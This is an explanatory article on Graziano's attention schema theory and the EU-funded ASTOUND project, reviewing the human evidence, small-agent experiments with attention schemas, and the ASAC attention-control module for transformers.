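# Attention Schema Theory as the design basis for ASTOUND's conversational agent

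## The theory and the proposal to build a chatbot on it, 2011 to 2022

ASTOUND was an EU-funded research project to build a chatbot with "artificial consciousness". It began in December 2022 and based the chatbot's design on attention schema theory (AST), an account of consciousness that Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano first proposed in 2011. The theory holds that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of that attention, and that people believe they have an inner awareness because of what this model contains. ASTOUND's members reasoned that a machine could have the same kind of model, and that this would make a chatbot better at conversation.

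### Attention and the brain's model of it

Attention is the selection of some signals for deeper processing than others. *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (Wilterson and Graziano, 2021) describes sights, sounds, memories and thoughts competing in the cerebral cortex until a few win and dominate larger networks. Researchers often picture visual attention as a spotlight, inside which the signal stands out better from the noise. The spotlight can move while the eyes stay still. Psychologists call attention exogenous when something like a sudden flash draws it, and endogenous when a person directs it in pursuit of a goal. AST is chiefly about endogenous attention.

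The argument starts from the engineering principle that a good controller needs a model of the thing it controls. To control an arm, the brain maintains a body schema, which describes the limb's shape, joints and current position, and predicts where it will be in a moment and what a given command to the muscles will do. Graziano treats attention as another thing the brain has to control. Because attention changes from moment to moment, the brain should need an attention schema, a constantly updated sketch that describes the present state of attention and predicts where it will go and what it will cause. Wilterson, Kemper and colleagues extend the analogy in *Attention control and the attention schema theory of consciousness* (2020). They compare endogenous attention to the motor system moving the arm, which requires a model, and exogenous attention to an outside object pushing the arm, which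 does not.

The same paper separates three claims about this schema. The first, already given, is that a model of one's own attention helps to control it. The second is that a model of other people's attention helps to predict their behavior. For example, the more John attends to something, the more likely he is to react to it or remember it later. On this view, the attention schema is a component of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or attend to. The third claim is about consciousness. *The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) states that the content of the model leads a brain to conclude that it has a subjective experience.

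Graziano illustrates the third claim with the example of seeing an apple. The visual system builds a model of the apple, including its shape and colour. A second, cruder model represents the act of attending to the apple. It leaves out neurons, synapses and pathways because those details aren't needed to steer attention. Higher cognition draws on this second model, which represents attention as something without physical substance that can move about and take hold of objects, so the person reports an ineffable experience of the apple. Wilterson and Graziano compare this with a phantom limb. An amputee may still feel an arm because the body schema continues to represent one, as a sort of shell without bones or tendons.

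According to Wilterson and colleagues, the information about the apple stays in the visual system, and the schema only adds a further piece of information that lets the person say they are conscious of the apple. They reject the reading that information becomes conscious by entering the schema.

Any one of the three claims could be true while another is false. A schema might help a system control its attention without contributing to anyone's belief in an inner life, and a model that works well for one's own attention might predict John's poorly. The second claim is the most obviously useful for a chatbot, but experimenters have tested the first most directly.

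### The evidence from human attention

If awareness reflects a working model of attention, a person who attends to something without being aware of it should have trouble controlling that attention. A stimulus should still be able to draw the person's attention automatically (exogenous capture), because this needs no model.

*Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (Thorat and Chopra, 2026) describes in detail an often-cited experiment that Tsushima and colleagues published in 2006. Participants picked two digits out of a rapid stream of letters while dots moved in the background. When 5% of the dots moved together, too few for people to tell the direction, performance on the digits fell sharply. When 20% moved together, people could tell the direction and performance recovered. The experimenters then lowered the contrast of the dots, so that more had to move together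 for the motion to be visible, and the drop in performance shifted accordingly. Motion that people could not make out distracted them more than motion they could see plainly. Wilterson and colleagues attribute this to a gap in the attention schema, arguing that the brain cannot stop attention from going to a distractor when its model of attention does not represent that shift.

Their own experiments tried to separate the two kinds of attention within one task. A cue flashed for 35 milliseconds somewhere on a screen. Half a second after the cue's onset, a slanted line appeared, and on 70% of trials it was to one particular side of the cue. In the second experiment, participants could see the cue, but nobody told them the rule and none of them noticed it. They still learned it, responding about 10 milliseconds faster when the line appeared on the likely side. In the third experiment, a change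 of colour made the cue invisible. It still drew attention to its own location, but the advantage of the likely side shrank to about 4 milliseconds, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

This is what AST predicts, but the gap between the two advantages could be due to chance. The advantages have standard errors of 4.3 and 2.9 milliseconds, so the gap is only about 1.3 times its own standard error. A fourth experiment ran 600 trials instead of 200. There was no clear sign of learning in the first 500, but an advantage of nearly 11 milliseconds appeared in the last 100, although participants still reported no awareness of the cue. Wilterson and colleagues suggest that a slow kind of learning that does not use a model may eventually have produced this advantage. It is therefore safer to say that control without awareness is slower and weaker than to say it is absent.

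Other studies have found similar results, with similar reservations. McCormick (1997) told participants that a target would usually appear opposite a cue. They responded faster to targets opposite the cue when they had seen it, and faster to targets at the cue's own location when they had not. But a cue that people see may also leave more information in the brain, and McCormick did not measure how much. Lin and Murray (2015) found that people stopped favouring a repeatedly cued location only if the cues were visible, but the visible and invisible cues differed physically. Thorat and Chopra conclude that, of the functions, control of attention has the clearest link to awareness. They add that the link does not show that awareness is the cause, since a stronger signal may set off a common process that produces both.

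### What follows for machines

AST lends itself to engineering because it treats consciousness as a matter of information. Wilterson and Graziano argue that whatever people believe about themselves must come from information in the brain, because otherwise they could not think or say it. A machine with the same kind of information about its own attention would then have as much reason to believe the same about itself.

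In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues, a group of nineteen researchers from AI, neuroscience and philosophy, derived fourteen "indicator properties" from the main scientific theories of consciousness. They argued that a system with more of these properties is more likely to be conscious. The property drawn from Graziano's theory, AST-1, is "a predictive model representing and enabling control over the current state of attention", so a record of only where attention is now would not satisfy it. Prediction matters, they explain, because a system that can foresee being distracted from an important task can adjust beforehand. The list rests on the working assumption of computational functionalism, which many philosophers dispute and which holds that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness.

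Graziano is more cautious about machines than the phrase "artificial consciousness" suggests. In 2021 he and Wilterson gave a small artificial agent a simple attention schema for a ball-catching game. In their paper, they answered "yes and no" to the question of whether the agent was conscious. It had a simple version of some of the information that may lead humans to believe they have subjective experience, but it lacked the complex cognition to form that belief and the language to report it. They wrote that they hoped to reduce the mystique of consciousness and were not making an inflated claim about the agent.

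Critics object that Attention Schema Theory (AST) explains why people report experience but does not explain experience itself. Thorat and Chopra, who draw on the philosophers David Chalmers and François Kammerer, grant that a sketchy self-model may explain why people describe awareness incompletely. But they think it does not yet explain why a pain hurts, why the world seems directly present, or why people have such a persistent sense that experience can't be reduced to anything physical. Butlin and colleagues also note that one could read AST either as an attempt to explain consciousness away or as a statement of the conditions for having it.

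Graziano accepts that his view has something in common with that of the "illusionists", who hold that conscious experience is an illusion, but he prefers to call awareness a caricature because it depicts a real process in the brain, attention. The distortion is also useful, and nobody can choose to switch it off. This answers the objection that the theory makes awareness a mere mistake. It is a weaker answer to the objection about pain, because a simplified model of attention explains little about what hurting is like. The two sides disagree about whether anything remains to be explained once we have explained why people believe they have conscious experience, and no experiment on the control of attention will settle that.

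Researchers still disagree about machine consciousness. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model for weighing the evidence. For current language models, its output ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions they used. They warn against treating this as a measured range of probabilities. Engineers who promised to build a conscious system would first have to define consciousness.

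### The call and the consortium

ASTOUND was proposed in response to "Awareness Inside", a funding call that the European Innovation Council (EIC), the EU's funder of high-risk technology, opened in June 2021 with a deadline of 27 October. According to the EIC's *EIC Pathfinder challenge*, applicants had to deliver a concept of awareness that applied beyond humans, provide a way to recognise or measure it, demonstrate what it added to some technology, and define an approach to "awareness engineering", including its ethical limits. The suggested uses included chatbot conversation. The call also mentioned an argument that people will not accept robots or chatbots as trustworthy partners unless they can ascribe some awareness to them. This argument is about how machines appear to their users, so it could hold whether or not the machines are aware.

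Eight projects won funding. The European Innovation Council's *EIC Pathfinder Challenges*, the list of winners, put ASTOUND down for €3,330,898 over 36 months and named Indeep AI, a Spanish company, as coordinator. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the project's report on its first year in the EU's research database, sets out who did what:

- Indeep AI worked with Graziano on a version of AST for transformers, the neural network design behind today's language models.
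- The Universidad Politécnica de Madrid brought experience with conversational systems and with automatic ways of scoring dialogue.
- The École Normale Supérieure in Paris was to look for biases in language and ways to remove the undesired behaviour that a chatbot picks up from its training data.
- The University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf was to study the effects on people of talking to the chatbot, and planned a "Turing-Graziano test" for consciousness in humans and machines.

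ASTOUND's *Partners* also lists the firm Alien Technology Transfer, and gives Graziano's field as theory of consciousness. His role was to work out what AST implies for producing and understanding language. This required a good deal of work because the experiments on people described above, like the ball-catching agent, concern attention to places in a visual field. ASTOUND acknowledges on its website that language is related to consciousness in a "more subtle" way.

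### The planned agent and its promised gains

CORDIS's *A new way to bring consciousness to AI*, the official summary of the grant, opens by claiming that deep learning will not deliver human-level intelligence without consciousness. It then describes a three-part architecture. The attention layers of a deep neural network would supply the attention. In a transformer, these layers compute attention scores, numbers that set how strongly each piece of the input influences each other piece. A long-term memory would let stored information interact with outside input. An attention schema would sit above both and "determine empathic and trustworthy decision-making".

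The first and third parts follow the theory, provided that a transformer's attention is enough like the brain's for a model of it to serve the same function. The memory does not come from any of AST's three claims, though it might well be useful in a chatbot anyway. The proposal also expects more of the schema than Graziano does. In the theory, a schema helps to direct attention and to predict other people. Predicting people is as useful to a manipulative agent as to an empathic one, and nothing in AST makes the resulting decisions trustworthy.

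ASTOUND's working definition of consciousness was much narrower than the language of the grant. In *Awareness in robotics* (Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper by the eight projects, the ASTOUND team relates artificial consciousness to an agent's ability to predict where its own attention and that of others will go next. The team writes that this ability gives rise to a representation of attending, which the agent can then report on, for instance in words. An agent could therefore meet the definition by forecasting attention correctly and reporting the forecast. The definition includes much of AST, namely the predictive model, its extension to other minds and a basis for reports. It omits control of attention, which AST-1 requires, although the planned design included an "attention controller". It also omits the belief in a non-physical awareness, which Graziano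 developed the theory to explain.

The project promised to verify that an attention schema would "unambiguously" improve a chatbot. The chatbot would choose a level of formality and style better suited to the occasion, adapt better to the person it was talking to, stay coherent over long conversations, and do better at a natural language understanding task. ASTOUND's website also lists greater user engagement and "full personalization" as benefits.

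These hopes are testable, but their wording has one problem. The joint paper also describes artificial consciousness as the quality of a conversational system that allows coherent discussion in context. If the term means that, the claim that artificial consciousness improves coherence is true by definition. The hypothesis has content only if "artificial consciousness" means the attention schema, as it does on the project's website, and someone compares an agent that has the schema with an otherwise identical agent that lacks it. The plan included a comparison of this sort, in which the Hamburg group would study how people respond to a "conscious" chatbot and to one without consciousness.

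## Tests of an attention schema in small artificial agents, 2021 to 2025

When ASTOUND began, the main evidence that a machine could benefit from an attention schema was the ball-catching agent that Wilterson and Graziano had built at Princeton. Other groups soon let agents form the schema themselves, applied it to the kind of attention that transformers use, and had agents work in pairs. These agents are far smaller than a chatbot, but researchers can compare the same network with and without a schema, which nobody can do in people.

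### A ball game with a supplied schema

The agent that Wilterson and Graziano built sees a field of 10 × 10 pixels. The ball is a single black pixel, and at every step each of the other pixels has an even chance of turning black, so the ball is very hard to pick out. The noise disappears only inside a 3 × 3 "spotlight", which the agent can move one pixel at a time in any of eight directions. The agent also slides a paddle three pixels wide along the bottom row, which has no noise. A second 10 × 10 array serves as the attention schema. It is blank except for a black 3 × 3 square showing where the spotlight is now, and it contains no information about the ball.

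A game lasts ten steps. The ball appears somewhere in the top row with the spotlight already on it, which imitates how a sudden event captures a person's attention. After that, the agent must move the spotlight itself. The ball falls one row per step, diagonally at first and then straight down once it is above a randomly chosen end point, so the agent cannot tell from the first few steps where it will land. The agent gains half a point for each step in which the spotlight covers the ball and loses half a point for each step in which it does not. It gains 2 points for catching the ball and loses 2 for missing it. An agent that tracks the ball on eight of the ten steps and then catches it scores 4 − 1 + 2 = 5 points, out of a possible 7.

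The network has three layers of 200 artificial neurons and a memory of the earlier steps in the current game. It began with random connections and had to learn everything from pixels and rewards, including that it had a paddle. Training ran for 1,500 rounds of 100 games, with 200 test games after each round, and the researchers repeated the process five times from different random starts.

With the schema, the agent's tracking score rose from below zero to about 3.5 out of 5, which means the spotlight was on the ball in about 85% of steps. The agent scored about 0.8 out of 2 for catching, which means it caught roughly 70% of the balls. When the researchers left the second array blank throughout training, the tracking score reached only about 0.4, or about 54% of steps. The gap was far larger than the variation among the five runs.

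Wilterson and Graziano also trained an agent with the schema and then blanked the schema's array during test games, and its performance fell sharply. This is weaker evidence, because a network that has learned to rely on an input will usually do badly when that input is removed, whatever it represents. Training an agent without the schema from the start is a fairer test, and they call it the central experiment of their study.

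Wilterson and Graziano address the objection that one agent simply received useful information that the other did not. They argue that the spotlight's location was already implicit in the visual field, as a clear patch in the noise, and that an extra hundred inputs could even have slowed a small network down. They concede that a larger network, or more than 150,000 training games, might have made the schema unnecessary, and claim only that having one makes control much easier.

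The reply shows that the task was solvable in principle without a schema. Still, one agent was given a clean readout of information the other had to extract from a noisy image, so it isn't very surprising that the readout helped. The experiment also leaves open whether a learning system would build such a readout for itself, as AST supposes evolution did. The readout only described where attention was and had been. The researchers argue that the agent must have learned the predictive part, such as what happens when the spotlight leaves the ball, and stored it in its connections. But they infer this from the agent's success and did not look for it in the network.

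### A schema that the agent forms itself

In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) asked whether the schema has to be supplied. Their agent played nearly the same game, but the black square in its second array no longer followed the spotlight. The square started each game at the spotlight's position, and the agent then moved it as a separate action, with no reward for any particular movement. To keep learning manageable, the researchers allowed only downward and diagonal moves. They also removed the agent's memory of earlier steps.

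At the original noise level, the agent scored 3.74 out of 4 for tracking in this version of the game and 1.73 out of 2 for catching. It had evidently learned to use the square, because the scores fell to 0.93 and −0.03 when the researchers replaced its chosen movements of the square with random ones. An agent trained without the square scored even lower, at −0.39 and −0.84.

To find out whether that use amounted to an attention schema, they trained another network to guess the spotlight's position, one of 64, from the square alone. It was right 61% of the time, against 1.6% by chance. Much of this accuracy comes from the set-up. The square and the spotlight start together and both drop one row per step, so a network could guess the position 40% of the time even when the square moved at random. A more informative comparison is between the noisy picture alone, which gave 60% accuracy, and the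 picture and square together, which gave 81%. The 60% result also qualifies Wilterson and Graziano's reply, because it shows that although the spotlight's position may be implicit in the picture, a network given one frame at a time often fails to find it.

The agent often put the square in a different column from the spotlight instead of copying the spotlight's position, and the square gave hints that the agent could combine with what it saw. An agent with an exact, hard-wired copy scored no better, at 3.73 and 1.77. These results fit AST, which has always described the schema as a sketch. Piefke and colleagues add that if human awareness draws on such a schema, people may be aware of only part of what their attention is doing.

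The square was most useful at intermediate noise, when each pixel outside the spotlight had a 50% chance of being black. Moving the square at random did less harm towards either extreme. With no noise the ball is plainly visible, and with every outside pixel black the spotlight is easy to see. An attention schema therefore seems to help when a system depends on its attention but cannot easily tell where that attention is. Piefke and colleagues trained only one agent at each noise level, so the exact shape of this pattern is uncertain. They also gave the square the spotlight's size and starting point, so much of the schema was already built in, and they acknowledge that the next test should use a resource without this structure.

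### Agents that work together

In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023), Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, a group based mainly at the Mila institute in Montreal, tried to test the claim that a schema also helps with understanding others. They used teams of agents because a ball game for one player cannot test this claim. They also replaced the moving spotlight with the attention used in transformers.

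In that mechanism, the network turns each piece of input into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys to get the attention scores, and then uses the scores to take a weighted average of the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of a key. The softmax function turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to one, so giving more weight to one piece of the input leaves less for the others.

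Liu and colleagues added a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step. It learns to predict the result of the agent's attention, with a training penalty equal to the square of its error. It also produces a mask of ones and zeros that multiplies the attention scores, so that a zero shuts off the corresponding piece of input. This schema is learned, makes predictions and controls attention, which brings it closer than the 2021 array to the indicator property AST-1. The prediction is modest, though, because it covers the attention the network is about to apply, not where attention will go several moves later. A later design for transformers, *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025), instead uses a set of learned codes as the schema.

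They compared this arrangement with four others, in which the recurrent network was absent, came before attention, came after it, or ran alongside it. In the game GhostRun, agents with a partial view of a grid try to keep ghosts out of sight, and the whole team loses reward for every ghost that any agent can see. The agents with the schema did best over ten runs, both in the environment they had trained in and in an altered one. The mask worked better when applied to the attention scores than to the output of attention or the agent's actions. Agents with the schema also did best in MazeCleaners, in which two agents clean a maze together.

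The researchers call the advantage "marginal" and the results preliminary. The games also don't isolate social understanding, because a team would earn more if each member just controlled its own attention better. Liu and colleagues left to future work whether the module can represent another agent's attention and whether it helps with language.

Later papers describe these results more favorably. One, co-authored by Graziano, states that a schema "greatly improves performance" when agents have to cooperate, citing only Liu and colleagues. In *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* (2026), Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues describe consistent improvements in cooperative tasks, but two of the four studies they cite are the ball games, in which each agent played alone.

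The Montreal study is the closest of these experiments to ASTOUND. The EU's list of the project's results, on the CORDIS page *Improving social competences of virtual agents through artificial consciousness*, includes it, as does the publications page on ASTOUND's website. The paper acknowledges discussions with the ASTOUND team about AST and the control of attention in transformers, but all the funding it lists is Canadian.

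### Reading another network's attention

*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024; revised August 2025), from Graziano's laboratory, tested social understanding more directly. It adapted an experiment in which people watched a spotlight move around a picture and judged whether it followed a real person's recorded gaze or the same gaze positions in a scrambled order. They did better than chance, which suggests that people have some implicit knowledge of how attention normally behaves.

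For the artificial version, the researchers trained small vision transformers to tell two kinds of picture apart, for example golf balls from garbage trucks. Some had a schema based on the design by Liu and colleagues. A "sender" network then classified pictures while the researchers recorded its attention scores, and they made a scrambled copy of each record. A "receiver" network, whose weights they had frozen except in its final block, learned from 1,314 labelled records to tell real from scrambled. Its accuracy on 146 new ones, averaged over 27 measurements for each pairing, was as follows (guessing would give 50%):

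| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

A schema in the receiver improved accuracy, but a schema in the sender improved it much more, by about 18 points when the receiver had no schema and about 26 when it had one. So the main effect of a schema was to make a network's attention easier for others to read.

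The networks with a schema were no better at classifying pictures, or at learning a second picture task after the first. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the benefit is specific to judging attention and does not come from a more complex network. If the schema improved the network's control of its own attention, this brought no measurable gain, at least on this easy task.

They connect the sender effect with Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, a study by researchers at Princeton and AE Studio, a California company. Its networks classified handwritten digits, small photographs or film reviews. As a side task, they also predicted the activity of their own inner neurons. The quantity that training tried to minimise was

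L = w_c L_c + (w_s / n)(â − a)²

where L_c is the error on the main task, a is the actual activity of n neurons, â is the network's prediction of it, and the two w's set how much each task counts. Training can shrink the last term in two ways. It can improve the prediction, or it can change the activity so that there is less to predict.

The second of these seems to have happened. Networks with the side task ended up with a narrower spread of weights in the final layer and a lower "real log canonical threshold", a measure of how many parameters a network effectively uses. In most cases, the more the side task counted, the simpler the network became. Accuracy on the main task hardly changed, apart from a slight gain on film reviews. However, the smallest digit networks failed to learn when the side task counted too heavily. Premakumar and colleagues proposed that such networks should also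 be easier for others to model, but they did not test this. Their networks predicted neural activity in general, not attention.

The results of Farrell and colleagues fit that proposal but do not rule out a simpler explanation. For senders with a schema, the researchers recorded the attention scores after the mask had set some of them to zero. A pattern with many zeros may be easier to tell from a scrambled version whether or not the network has learned to predict itself. The study did not include a network with the mask but without the prediction task, which would help to separate the two explanations.

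In a further experiment, two networks took turns colouring the same picture. Each could see what its partner had coloured earlier but not what it was about to choose. The shared reward for a turn was

R = 0.5 × (new pixels) / (1 + 1.7 × (overlapping pixels))

so ten new pixels would earn 5 points with no overlap, but fewer than 2 if the networks had both chosen even one of the same pixels. Over 15 repetitions, pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average of 2.04, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without any schema 1.76. The best pairs therefore earned about 16% more than the worst.

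In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema coloured more and more pixels during training, while its partner with a schema coloured few. Farrell and colleagues take this as a sign that the schema had made the partner predictable, so that the other network could safely colour more of the picture. A partner that colours few pixels may also simply be easy to avoid. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that a network might become predictable by making simpler moves, and that being predictable would probably be a disadvantage in a competition.

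The paper lists AE Studio and the US National Institute of Mental Health as its funders. ASTOUND did not fund the work. The AE Studio grant also paid for the study by Premakumar and colleagues.

### From transformers to people

Whether any of this carries over to people depends partly on how far attention in a transformer resembles attention in a brain. Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024), in *From Cognition to Computation*, the review that Farrell and colleagues cite for the sceptical side, grant that both select some information over the rest and interpret it in context. They then list three differences:

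- **Capacity.** Human attention is scarce. In a well-known experiment, half of the people counting basketball passes in a video failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. A transformer with enough computing power processes all of its input in parallel.
- **Goals.** People can direct their attention in pursuit of a goal, whereas a transformer's attention depends entirely on its input and on patterns learned in training.
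- **Intention.** People attend deliberately, and they show others what they are attending to, for instance with their eyes. Zhao and colleagues find no comparable mental states in a transformer.

Other researchers dispute whether the word "attention" fits. *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* (2023) argues that these layers group parts of an image that belong together. By contrast, *Self-supervised transformers predict dynamics of object-based attention in humans* uses such grouping to model how human attention spreads through an object. Both papers could be right about what the layers compute, since grouping may be part of what attention does in people.

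The point about goals has become weaker as language models have improved. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) gives a model instructions for working through a long document. The model names the passage it needs next, switches to a mode for examining that passage, and later reasons in a mode where it cannot see the document. This resembles endogenous control, but the model exercises it by writing commands, not through a schema of its attention scores.

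Farrell and colleagues accept that the mechanisms are very different but argue that the principle is the same. In both cases, attention selects what will influence later processing and therefore behaviour, so a model of attention should help to predict behaviour. This argument is convincing for prediction but less so for control, where the difference in capacity matters. The ball-catching agent could see clearly in only nine pixels out of a hundred and did badly if it lost track of them. A transformer with access to its whole input has less need to track its attention, which may be why the schema did not improve picture classification.

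The table above is most relevant to ASTOUND if the chatbot is treated as the receiver and the person as the sender. When the sender lacked a schema, accuracy was barely above chance, and giving the receiver a schema raised it by less than two points, a difference about as large as its standard error. AST holds that people have attention schemas, which would put them in the row where the receiver's schema added ten points. But the senders in that row had the same design as the receivers, including the type of schema. The receivers also had direct access to the senders' attention scores and learned from more than a thousand labelled examples. A chatbot has to infer what a person is attending to from what the person writes, and none of these experiments tested that.

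The larger effect would make the chatbot easier for the person to read. That could be valuable, but ASTOUND promised a different benefit, a chatbot that adapts better to the person it is talking to. People can't see a chatbot's attention scores, so they would notice the benefit only if it showed in the chatbot's replies.

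## The attention controller for transformers, 2023 to 2025

ASTOUND started from the ball-catching agent, which steered a spotlight of attention. A chatbot has no such spotlight, so the project needed a schema for the attention scores inside a transformer, and work on one began within weeks. Guido Manzi of Alien Technology Transfer led a discussion of the design on 18 January 2023, according to the project's blog (ASTOUND, 2023). His team proposed an architecture that could be combined with existing models, and Graziano commented on how it related to his theory. ASTOUND's (2023) notes on the February meeting describe a plan for the chatbot's modules based on Manzi's proposal, so at this stage the partners meant to build the chatbot around the schema.

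According to CORDIS, Indeep AI and Graziano had adapted the theory for transformers by November 2023 and had run several experiments on it. The results were "promising", but the method needed improvement before it could handle more complex problems, and the partners had not yet applied it to conversation. The EIC dates the architecture's design to January 2024 and describes it as meant for integration into large language models.

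*Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, published in September 2025 by Krati Saxena, Federico Jurado Ruiz, Guido Manzi, Dianbo Liu and Alex Lamb, describes such a module in detail. ASAC is probably ASTOUND's design or a later version of it. Manzi had proposed the project's architecture, and he, Liu and Lamb all give email addresses at Alien Technology Transfer, which ASTOUND lists as a partner. Liu had also led the Montreal study of agents that work in teams. The name is similar to "Attention Controller based on an Attention Schema", which Della Santina and colleagues had used in describing ASTOUND's plans. The connection is still an inference, because the paper has no acknowledgements and the project's publication list on CORDIS leaves it out.

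### How the module works

ASAC sits inside a transformer's attention layers, between the step that computes the attention scores and the step that turns them into weights. It is a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), which engineers typically use to generate images. An autoencoder compresses its input, then rebuilds an approximation of it from the compressed form. "Vector-quantised" means the compressed form must come from a fixed list of options.

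The steps are easiest to follow with made-up numbers:

1. The network compares a query with its keys as usual. Suppose that three patches of an image get scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5.
2. An encoder, consisting of two small layers of artificial neurons, converts the scores into another list of numbers, say (0.9, 0.3).
3. The module replaces that list with the nearest entry in its "codebook", a table that it learns during training. If the entries are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), their squared distances from (0.9, 0.3) are 0.10, 1.30 and 0.50, so the module picks (1, 0).
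4. A decoder, also two layers, turns (1, 0) back into three scores, say 2.0, 0.5 and 0.5.
5. The module adds these to the original scores, which gives 4.0, 1.5 and 1.0. The softmax function then converts the totals into weights as before.

Without the module, the first patch would have received 63% of the weight. With it, the patch receives 88%.

Any other scores that the encoder places closest to (1, 0) would get the same addition. This is why Saxena and colleagues call the codebook entries attention schemas. They expect a trained transformer to have a limited number of distinct attention patterns, each suited to a group of inputs. Each entry represents one pattern and omits the details of individual cases, much as the brain's model of attention is supposed to leave out neurons and synapses. The researchers also expect this loss of detail to make the network less sensitive to noise. The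 codebooks in their image experiments had between 64 and 1,024 entries.

Training minimises a sum of three errors:

L = L_task + λ (L_recon + L_VQ)

L_task is the error on whatever the network is supposed to do, such as naming the object in a picture. L_recon is the average squared difference between the original scores and the rebuilt ones. In the example, only the second score is off, by 0.5, so L_recon is 0.25 / 3, or about 0.083. L_VQ measures how badly the encoder's output fits the codebook:

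L_VQ = ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β ‖z − sg[e]‖²

Here z is the encoder's output, e is the chosen entry, and "sg" marks a quantity that is treated as fixed during training. The first term therefore moves the entry towards the output, and the second moves the output towards the entry. The researchers set β to 1, so in the example L_VQ is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20.

In the image experiments, λ was 0.01. The two schema errors would then add less than 0.003 to the total, while the task error of a network in training might be 0.5 or more. Training therefore pushes the network somewhat toward modeling its attention accurately, but usually much more strongly toward getting the answer right.

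### Experiments on images

Most of the experiments used small vision transformers of four or six layers, trained from scratch, with the module in every layer. The module adds parameters, which could improve a network's results whatever the module does, so the researchers widened the ordinary networks until the parameter counts were almost equal. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the ordinary network had a width of 368 and the network with ASAC had a width of 256.

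The networks with ASAC learned faster and scored higher than those without it on nearly all the ordinary classification tasks, which included photographs, house numbers, items of clothing, typefaces, celebrities' faces and simple geometric figures. The paper presents these results mainly as curves, most of them averaged over three runs, and gives no table of accuracies. The researchers were able to do only one run on Places365, which has 1.8 million training photographs of scenes. The network with ASAC reached a high accuracy sooner, but both networks began to overfit after a few passes through the data.

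Another set of experiments gave one network two or more tasks and a label saying which to perform. The ordinary network received the label along with the picture. The researchers tried ASAC with the label there, in the module's decoder, or in both places. The average accuracies, in per cent, were as follows:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | ASAC, label with picture | ASAC, label in decoder | ASAC, label in both |
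|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about coloured shapes (Sort-of-CLEVR) | 63.2 | 67.1 | 73.2 | 71.1 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 96.8 | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 |
| Photographs and house numbers (CIFAR-10 and SVHN) | 85.9 | 86.6 | 84.3 | 86.6 |
| Triangles | 78.7 | 96.7 | 96.0 | 94.4 |
| Eye diseases (ODIR-5K) | 83.4 | 83.5 | 75.6 | 79.3 |

The first two columns of figures give the fairest comparison, because both networks get the label in the same place. ASAC is ahead on every dataset, but only its lead on triangles is large and clear. Its lead on coloured shapes is smaller than the ordinary network's 7.4-point variation between runs. On photographs and house numbers, the network with ASAC was also wider (320 against 300), so the two networks were not equal in size. For Places365, the researchers tried only the version with the label in both places. Its F1 score, which combines precision and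 recall, rose from 56.3 to 56.8.

In the triangles experiment, each picture shows three clusters of white dots on a black background. One task is to decide whether the clusters form an equilateral triangle, and the other is to decide whether most of them are in the upper half. The first task depends on comparing distances between separate parts of the picture, which a transformer relates through attention. A module that improves the attention scores might well help most on this task.

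The researchers also trained networks on clean pictures and tested them on altered ones. ASAC did better on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, but only marginally better on a corrupted set with 200 categories, where both networks did poorly. It had a clear advantage on triangles with clusters of unfamiliar shapes and sizes, and on polygons. For the polygon test, the networks were trained on figures with three, four or eight corners and 5% background noise, then tested on figures with five, six or seven corners and 25% noise.

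ASAC had mixed results against adversarial attacks, which slightly alter an image to make a network misclassify it. Against a one-step attack, it did worse than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and better on the clothing dataset at every attack strength. On CIFAR-100 and the house-number dataset, it did better only when the attacks were weak. Against an attack that takes many small steps, it did better on all four datasets.

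When the researchers reduced the amount of training data, ASAC did better at every size they tested. It also did better when they trained a network on one dataset and then briefly on another. With only a few examples from the second dataset, ASAC did better on CIFAR-10, but its results on house numbers were inconsistent.

Saxena and colleagues then compared which codebook entries the network used for each task. If the module allocates attention as the brain is thought to, similar tasks should share entries and dissimilar tasks should use different ones. Usage differed significantly between photographs and house numbers (p = 0.0052), but not between any two of the eight eye-disease tasks (p = 0.21 to 1.0). The researchers take this as evidence that the module reuses its resources for similar tasks.

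A simpler explanation is that the entries may depend on the kind of picture the network is given, whatever the task. The photographs and house numbers differ in both picture and task, while the eye-disease tasks all use the same kind of picture. The eye-disease networks may also have learned very little. Each task is to decide whether an image has one particular label out of eight. If every image had exactly one label, a network that always answered "no" would be right 87.5% of the time, which is more often than either network was. The triangle tasks would provide better evidence, because they use the same pictures for two quite different questions and the network clearly learned something, but the paper doesn't include that analysis.

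### Experiments on language

The language experiments matter more for a chatbot, but there were far fewer of them. Training a language model from scratch was too expensive, so the researchers used DistilBERT, a small pretrained model from 2019. Putting untrained modules into all its layers disrupted what it had already learned, so they added ASAC only to the last layer and fine-tuned the model on six tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests.

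ASAC scored higher on all six tasks, usually by very little. Accuracy rose from 89.9% to 90.5% on judging whether a film review is positive, from 88.5% to 89.0% on deciding whether a passage answers a question, and from 90.28% to 90.33% on spotting duplicate questions. On rating how similar two sentences are, the difference was well within what chance could produce. The gain was larger on RTE, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy there rose from 58.7% to 62.4%, or about ten more correct answers on a validation set of 277 examples.

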